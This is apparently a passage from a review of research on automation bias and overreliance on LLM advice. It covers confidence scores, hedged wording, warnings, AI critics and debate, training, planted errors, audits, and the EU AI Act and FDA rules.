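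Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is fairly good evidence that the cues together helped, although the true benefit could be small. But the average doesn't show whether the physicians still made full use of the correct recommendations. If all six cases counted equally, the same result could come from a 15.2-point gain on the three cases with false recommendations and no change on the others, or from a 20-point gain on the false ones and a 4.8-point loss on the correct ones.

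The trial also can't show which cue worked, because everyone in the treatment group saw both. Separating their effects would take four groups: one with neither cue, one with only the accuracy figure, one with only the traffic light and one with both. A fifth group, shown lights of random colours, would show whether physicians used the colour or just slowed down when they saw a light.

The light depends on the three raters not sharing the adviser's mistake. If each rater has a 20% chance of approving a false recommendation, all three will approve it 0.8% of the time when their errors are independent, and 20% of the time when they always make the same mistakes. Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests is 90%. If the raters give 95%, 90% and 40%, the average is 75% and the light turns red. If all three share the mistake, the light is orange when they each give 95% and green when they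 are all certain.

The raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 was also the adviser. This overlap probably mattered less in the trial than it would in a hospital, because the researchers had planted the errors and GPT-5.1 might never have made them itself. GPT-5.1 is more likely to approve its own accidental errors, and the other two models may have learned the same falsehoods from similar text. The trial may therefore overstate how well the light works against accidental errors.

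### General warnings

Many LLM products carry a warning such as "AI can make mistakes". Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a similar warning on 400 crowd workers. Participants answered two hard questions from the LSAT law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw GPT-4o advice that was randomly good or bad, and answered again.

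One group saw the advice with a reminder to verify it, another saw it with uncertain words highlighted, and a third saw only the reasoning and had to work out the final answer themselves. The table shows how often participants followed good and bad advice that differed from their first answer. For the jars, advice was good if it would have improved the participant's estimate, and following advice meant moving more than halfway towards it.

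| Form of the advice | LSAT: good / bad advice followed | Gap | Jars: good / bad advice followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% / 56% | 10 | 80% / 61% | 19 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% / 44% | 27 | 74% / 53% | 21 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% / 38% | 14 | 80% / 58% | 22 |
| Final answer left out | 58% / 37% | 21 | 45% / 45% | 0 |

On the LSAT questions, the reminder worked as a safeguard should, and it was the only version that significantly improved the ratio of good to bad reliance (p = 0.04). It made little difference on the jars. Leaving out the final answer reduced reliance on bad advice in both tasks, but on the jars it reduced reliance on good advice even more, perhaps because people didn't want to do the arithmetic.

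The success on the LSAT questions is based on only two questions per person. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that never changes. Their participants saw the reminder four times in about ten minutes, but a lawyer who uses an LLM every day would soon see it thousands of times.

More detailed warnings can lower trust without helping people decide when to rely on an AI. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 members of the public to see either a standard disclaimer or a series of cards about LLM risks. The cards reduced trust in LLMs for health information by about 0.45 standard deviations, and cards specifically about health reduced it further. But people who read the cards were no more confident about when to rely on an LLM.

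Among people who saw only the standard disclaimer, those with the least understanding of LLMs trusted them most. The cards narrowed this difference, which is encouraging, but Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes rather than reliance.

### What a confidence score can show

A general warning is the same for every answer, so it can't show users which ones to check. A confidence score might, if it is calibrated, which means that about 90% of the answers with a score of 90% are right, and so on for every other score. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers with perfectly calibrated scores:

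| Confidence score | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 | 720 | 80 |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 80 |

A user who checks every answer with a score of 60% and catches every error among them will still accept 80 false answers, half of all the false ones. Calibration alone also doesn't make a score useful. If the AI gave all 1,000 answers a score of 84%, it would still be perfectly calibrated, but the scores wouldn't help the user choose which answers to check.

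Confidence scores are often poorly calibrated. The simplest way to get one is to ask the model how sure it is, but *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) concludes that the reply reflects how committed the model is to its answer more than whether the answer is right. Another method is to use the probability the model gave to each word. But a model may split the probability between "doctor" and "physician" when either would be true, and give a high probability to a false date.

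A third method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This catches errors that vary from one attempt to the next. But if the model has learned a false fact, it may give the same wrong answer every time and score 100%. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a tool for scoring individual passages, acknowledges that measures based on agreement show the least uncertainty on these confident hallucinations. A user who checks only low-scoring passages will miss these errors.

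### How people use scores and highlights

Showing people an AI's uncertainty can even make them agree with it more. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 university graduates, none of whom had a medical job, eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

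| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of uncertainty | 82.0% | 47.2% | 34.8 |
| One score for the whole answer | 76.8% | 56.3% | 20.5 |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 81.6% | 50.6% | 31.0 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 88.1% | 58.3% | 29.8 |

None of the displays widened the gap. The differences between the gaps were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the displays made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. But highlighting significantly raised overall agreement, from 67% to 73%. Participants who saw a score for each step opened links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty information, and they searched the web less. They may have felt that the answers had already been checked.

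The researchers wanted to test the scores that LLMs actually produce, so they didn't select answers with good scores. Better scores might have helped. But *SpanUQ* points out that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text, even when the tool is good. This could explain why highlighting increased agreement here. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting reduced reliance on the LLM for LSAT questions, so its effect seems to depend heavily on the task and the display.

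People also disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that confidence and source labels had small effects on how people perceived an answer, and that these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

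Even physicians may treat a display of uncertainty as a reason to trust the AI. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased tissue on spinal scans. When they could see where the AI was uncertain, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. The faster review is a benefit if the physicians looked in the right places, but the trust ratings and times don't show whether they caught more or fewer of the AI's mistakes.

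### Hedged wording

An LLM can also express doubt in words. In an early experiment on this, *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 members of the public eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, half of which were wrong, and everyone could search the web.

| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
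|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI with no hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with hedges such as "It's not clear, but…" | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…" | 90.2% | 47.8% |

First-person hedges in the AI's answers raised participants' accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was wrong and did not appear to lower it when the AI was right, although this breakdown comes from an exploratory analysis. Even with these hedges, participants scored 17 points lower on the questions the AI got wrong than people without AI did.

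The hedges worked even though the researchers had added them at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Participants who saw first-person hedges reported using their own web searches for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. The hedges apparently prompted people to check, which is useful only if people can check and haven't grown used to the hedges. The hedges also made people less willing to use the system.

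Later work shows that people respond strongly to how certain an answer sounds. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Hedging can therefore be a powerful safeguard if the model hedges when it is likely to be wrong, but it is dangerous for the model to sound certain about a wrong answer.

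The same wording can have different effects in different languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that bilingual participants relied on about 66% of confidently worded answers in English and 79% in Japanese. Multiplying these rates by how often GPT-4o was overconfident in each language gives an estimated overreliance risk of 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. A developer who tests a hedge only in English could overestimate how well it protects users of other languages.

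The probabilities an LLM assigns to its answers sometimes indicate its reliability better than its wording does. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared these probabilities with how confident people were in the answers after reading the models' explanations. The probabilities matched the models' accuracy much better than people's confidence did, and people generally overestimated that accuracy. Wording based on the probabilities could convey some of this information, but it would still sound certain when a model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer.

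### A second AI as critic or opponent

A second AI could point out a specific mistake in an answer, whereas a confidence score or a hedge doesn't show the user what might be wrong. A specific mistake is also often easier to check than the whole answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people who saw an LLM's criticisms of a summary found about 50% more flaws in it.

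The closest test with professionals is *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), also from OpenAI. It found that an LLM trained to criticise code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to "correct" working code. Reviewers who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so in this case people filtered out some of its mistakes.

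False objections become a bigger problem as the first AI improves. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of false answers and 10% of true ones:

| First AI's accuracy | Correct objections per 1,000 answers | False objections per 1,000 answers | Share of objections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 95% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 99% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

With the most accurate AI, a user who accepted every objection would give up 99 true answers to avoid eight false ones. A user who noticed that most objections were wrong might stop reading them and would then miss the eight that were right.

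In a debate, two advisers argue for different answers before a human judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) tested this with human advisers and a story that the judge couldn't read in full. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% when they heard a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. This is a good comparison because judges received expert help in both conditions.

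Khan and colleagues used LLMs as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges who read the debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for judges without any help. Part of that difference must come from the quotations and other information in the debate rather than from the disagreement itself. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues found no improvement when people read just one argument for each side.

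In these debates, one of the two answers was always right, which is often not the case in professional work. If two LLMs argue for different false diagnoses, a physician who accepts either one will be wrong. A debate can also make a settled question look open. The judges were not specialists deciding cases in their own field, so the results don't show how much a debate would help a physician or a lawyer.

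### Courses on AI

Teaching people how AI fails is one of the most common recommendations, but few trials compare people who took a course with people who didn't. Qazi and colleagues tested only physicians who had already had training. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students attended a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then diagnosed a case before and after using a chatbot. Their improved accuracy with the chatbot is evidence that it helped, but the study had no group that missed the lecture, so it doesn't show whether the lecture contributed.

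Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned training in their experiment, and the consultants who received an overview of how to use GPT-4 did no better than those who got GPT-4 alone. The overview didn't specifically teach them to doubt GPT-4, but employers still shouldn't assume that a course on using AI also protects against its errors.

Training aimed directly at automation bias has had better results. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that it reduced errors of commission in a simulated flight task but not errors of omission, which leave nothing on the screen to check.

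Users may learn more from experiencing an AI system's failures than from being told about them. Bahner and colleagues tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), an experiment in which 24 people used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated plant. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but still not completely. A course on LLMs could similarly let physicians accept a convincing false diagnosis in a practice case and then show them the mistake. However, they might forget the lesson over time, and experts who have learned to catch an older model's errors may not recognise those of a newer one.

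*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends teaching young pathologists about AI's limits early and showing them confidence scores. It says a dedicated long-term study would be needed to establish how these scores affect their training. Both recommendations are reasonable but not yet tested.

### Accountability and pay

People might check more carefully if they expect to justify their decisions. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than others. But the effect may depend on what people are accountable for. A hospital that judges radiologists mainly on speed could lead them to check less.

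The evidence from professionals is weaker. In the 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they would be accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful. Professional pilots, physicians and lawyers are already answerable for their work, so another reminder may have little effect. Hancock, for example, missed the false references in a declaration he signed under penalty of perjury.

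Payment for accuracy has also had limited effects. It can make people try harder, but it can't give them the knowledge to recognise a plausible falsehood. In experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues, payment helped members of the public reject more false answers, but most of those who consulted a faulty AI still followed it. Bonuses made no significant difference to the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues.

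### Planted errors in routine work and local audits

An organisation can plant false AI outputs to test whether its staff catch them. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and then displays a message that the image was a test. A law firm could add a few false citations to AI-written drafts, or a hospital could add false statements to AI summaries in a training system.

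An organization can estimate how many accidental errors its reviewers miss by planting errors for them to find. Suppose a law firm plants 50 false citations in its drafts over a year, and its lawyers catch 35 of them, or 70%. If they also catch 14 accidental ones, there were probably about 20, so about six got through. This works only if the planted citations are as hard to spot as the accidental ones. The firm also has to make sure that no planted citation reaches a court.

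Planting errors could also keep people alert by making errors less rare. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) found that people missed fewer rare targets when researchers interrupted the task with short bursts in which targets were common and participants got feedback. But people who expect more targets may also report more that aren't there. An organisation should therefore measure both how many planted errors its staff catch and how often they reject true outputs. This evidence comes from image searches, so it only indirectly supports planting errors in LLM-written text.

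Regular local audits measure how often the AI itself is wrong on an organisation's own cases. The organisation draws a random sample of outputs and has experts check them thoroughly. Even if they find no errors in 300 outputs, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, because an AI with that error rate would pass such an audit about 5% of the time. The organisation also needs a new sample after a software update, because the old one came from a system it no longer uses.

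An audit can show where checking is worthwhile, though it can't make an individual user reject a false answer. If the AI is wrong on 1% of routine cases and 15% of cases with a rare complication, a hospital can require a full independent review of the second type. This reasoning is sound, but it isn't evidence from a trial comparing hospitals that audit their AI with hospitals that don't. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise propose many measures against overreliance, from changes in how developers train models to games that teach people about AI, but acknowledge a general lack of empirical evidence on overreliance in real use.

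### Laws that name automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The design must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely too much on the output. High-risk systems include certain systems used in hiring, education, law enforcement and medical devices.

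Before the Act was final, Kim and colleagues described Article 14 as requiring providers to develop and evaluate ways to prevent overreliance. The adopted wording on automation bias is weaker. It requires that people be enabled to stay aware of the tendency, but it doesn't require evidence that they reject more false outputs. A provider could plausibly try to satisfy that part with a warning in the instructions, although Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly and decide not to use it.

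Under the Act, these rules were originally due to apply to high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Since February 2025, the Act has separately required organisations to ensure that staff who use AI have sufficient AI literacy.

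In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, clinicians must be able to review the basis for the software's recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. In its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support, the Food and Drug Administration warned that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single answer or when a decision is urgent. In January 2026, the agency revised the guidance and became more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

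AHRQ, a US agency for research on healthcare quality, notes that keeping a human in the loop relies on people to review AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. The physicians who used CORA had the sources in front of them and judged every passage, but they still gave up most of their right answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

Awareness probably helps a little against errors of commission. The reminder to verify worked on one of two tasks, and training about automation bias reduced these errors. But Skitka's participants knew that their aid could be wrong, and most participants in Vicente and Matute's experiments noticed that their AI made mistakes, yet both groups often followed the advice anyway. There is even less reason to expect awareness to prevent errors of omission, which the training did not reduce.

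For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the AI Act requires a specific action and not just a state of mind. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But this protects people only if the two checks are independent, and in the flight experiment on training, crews of two made as many errors as individuals.

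Regulators could instead require providers to test their safeguards. A provider would give professionals a realistic mix of true and false outputs, with and without the safeguard, and report how often the professionals accepted each kind. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that rules against overreliance can't work without a precise way to measure it. The test would be artificial. Someone other than the provider should choose the false outputs, since the provider might pick ones that are easy to spot. But the test would show if a warning has no effect, or works only by making people ignore the AI.
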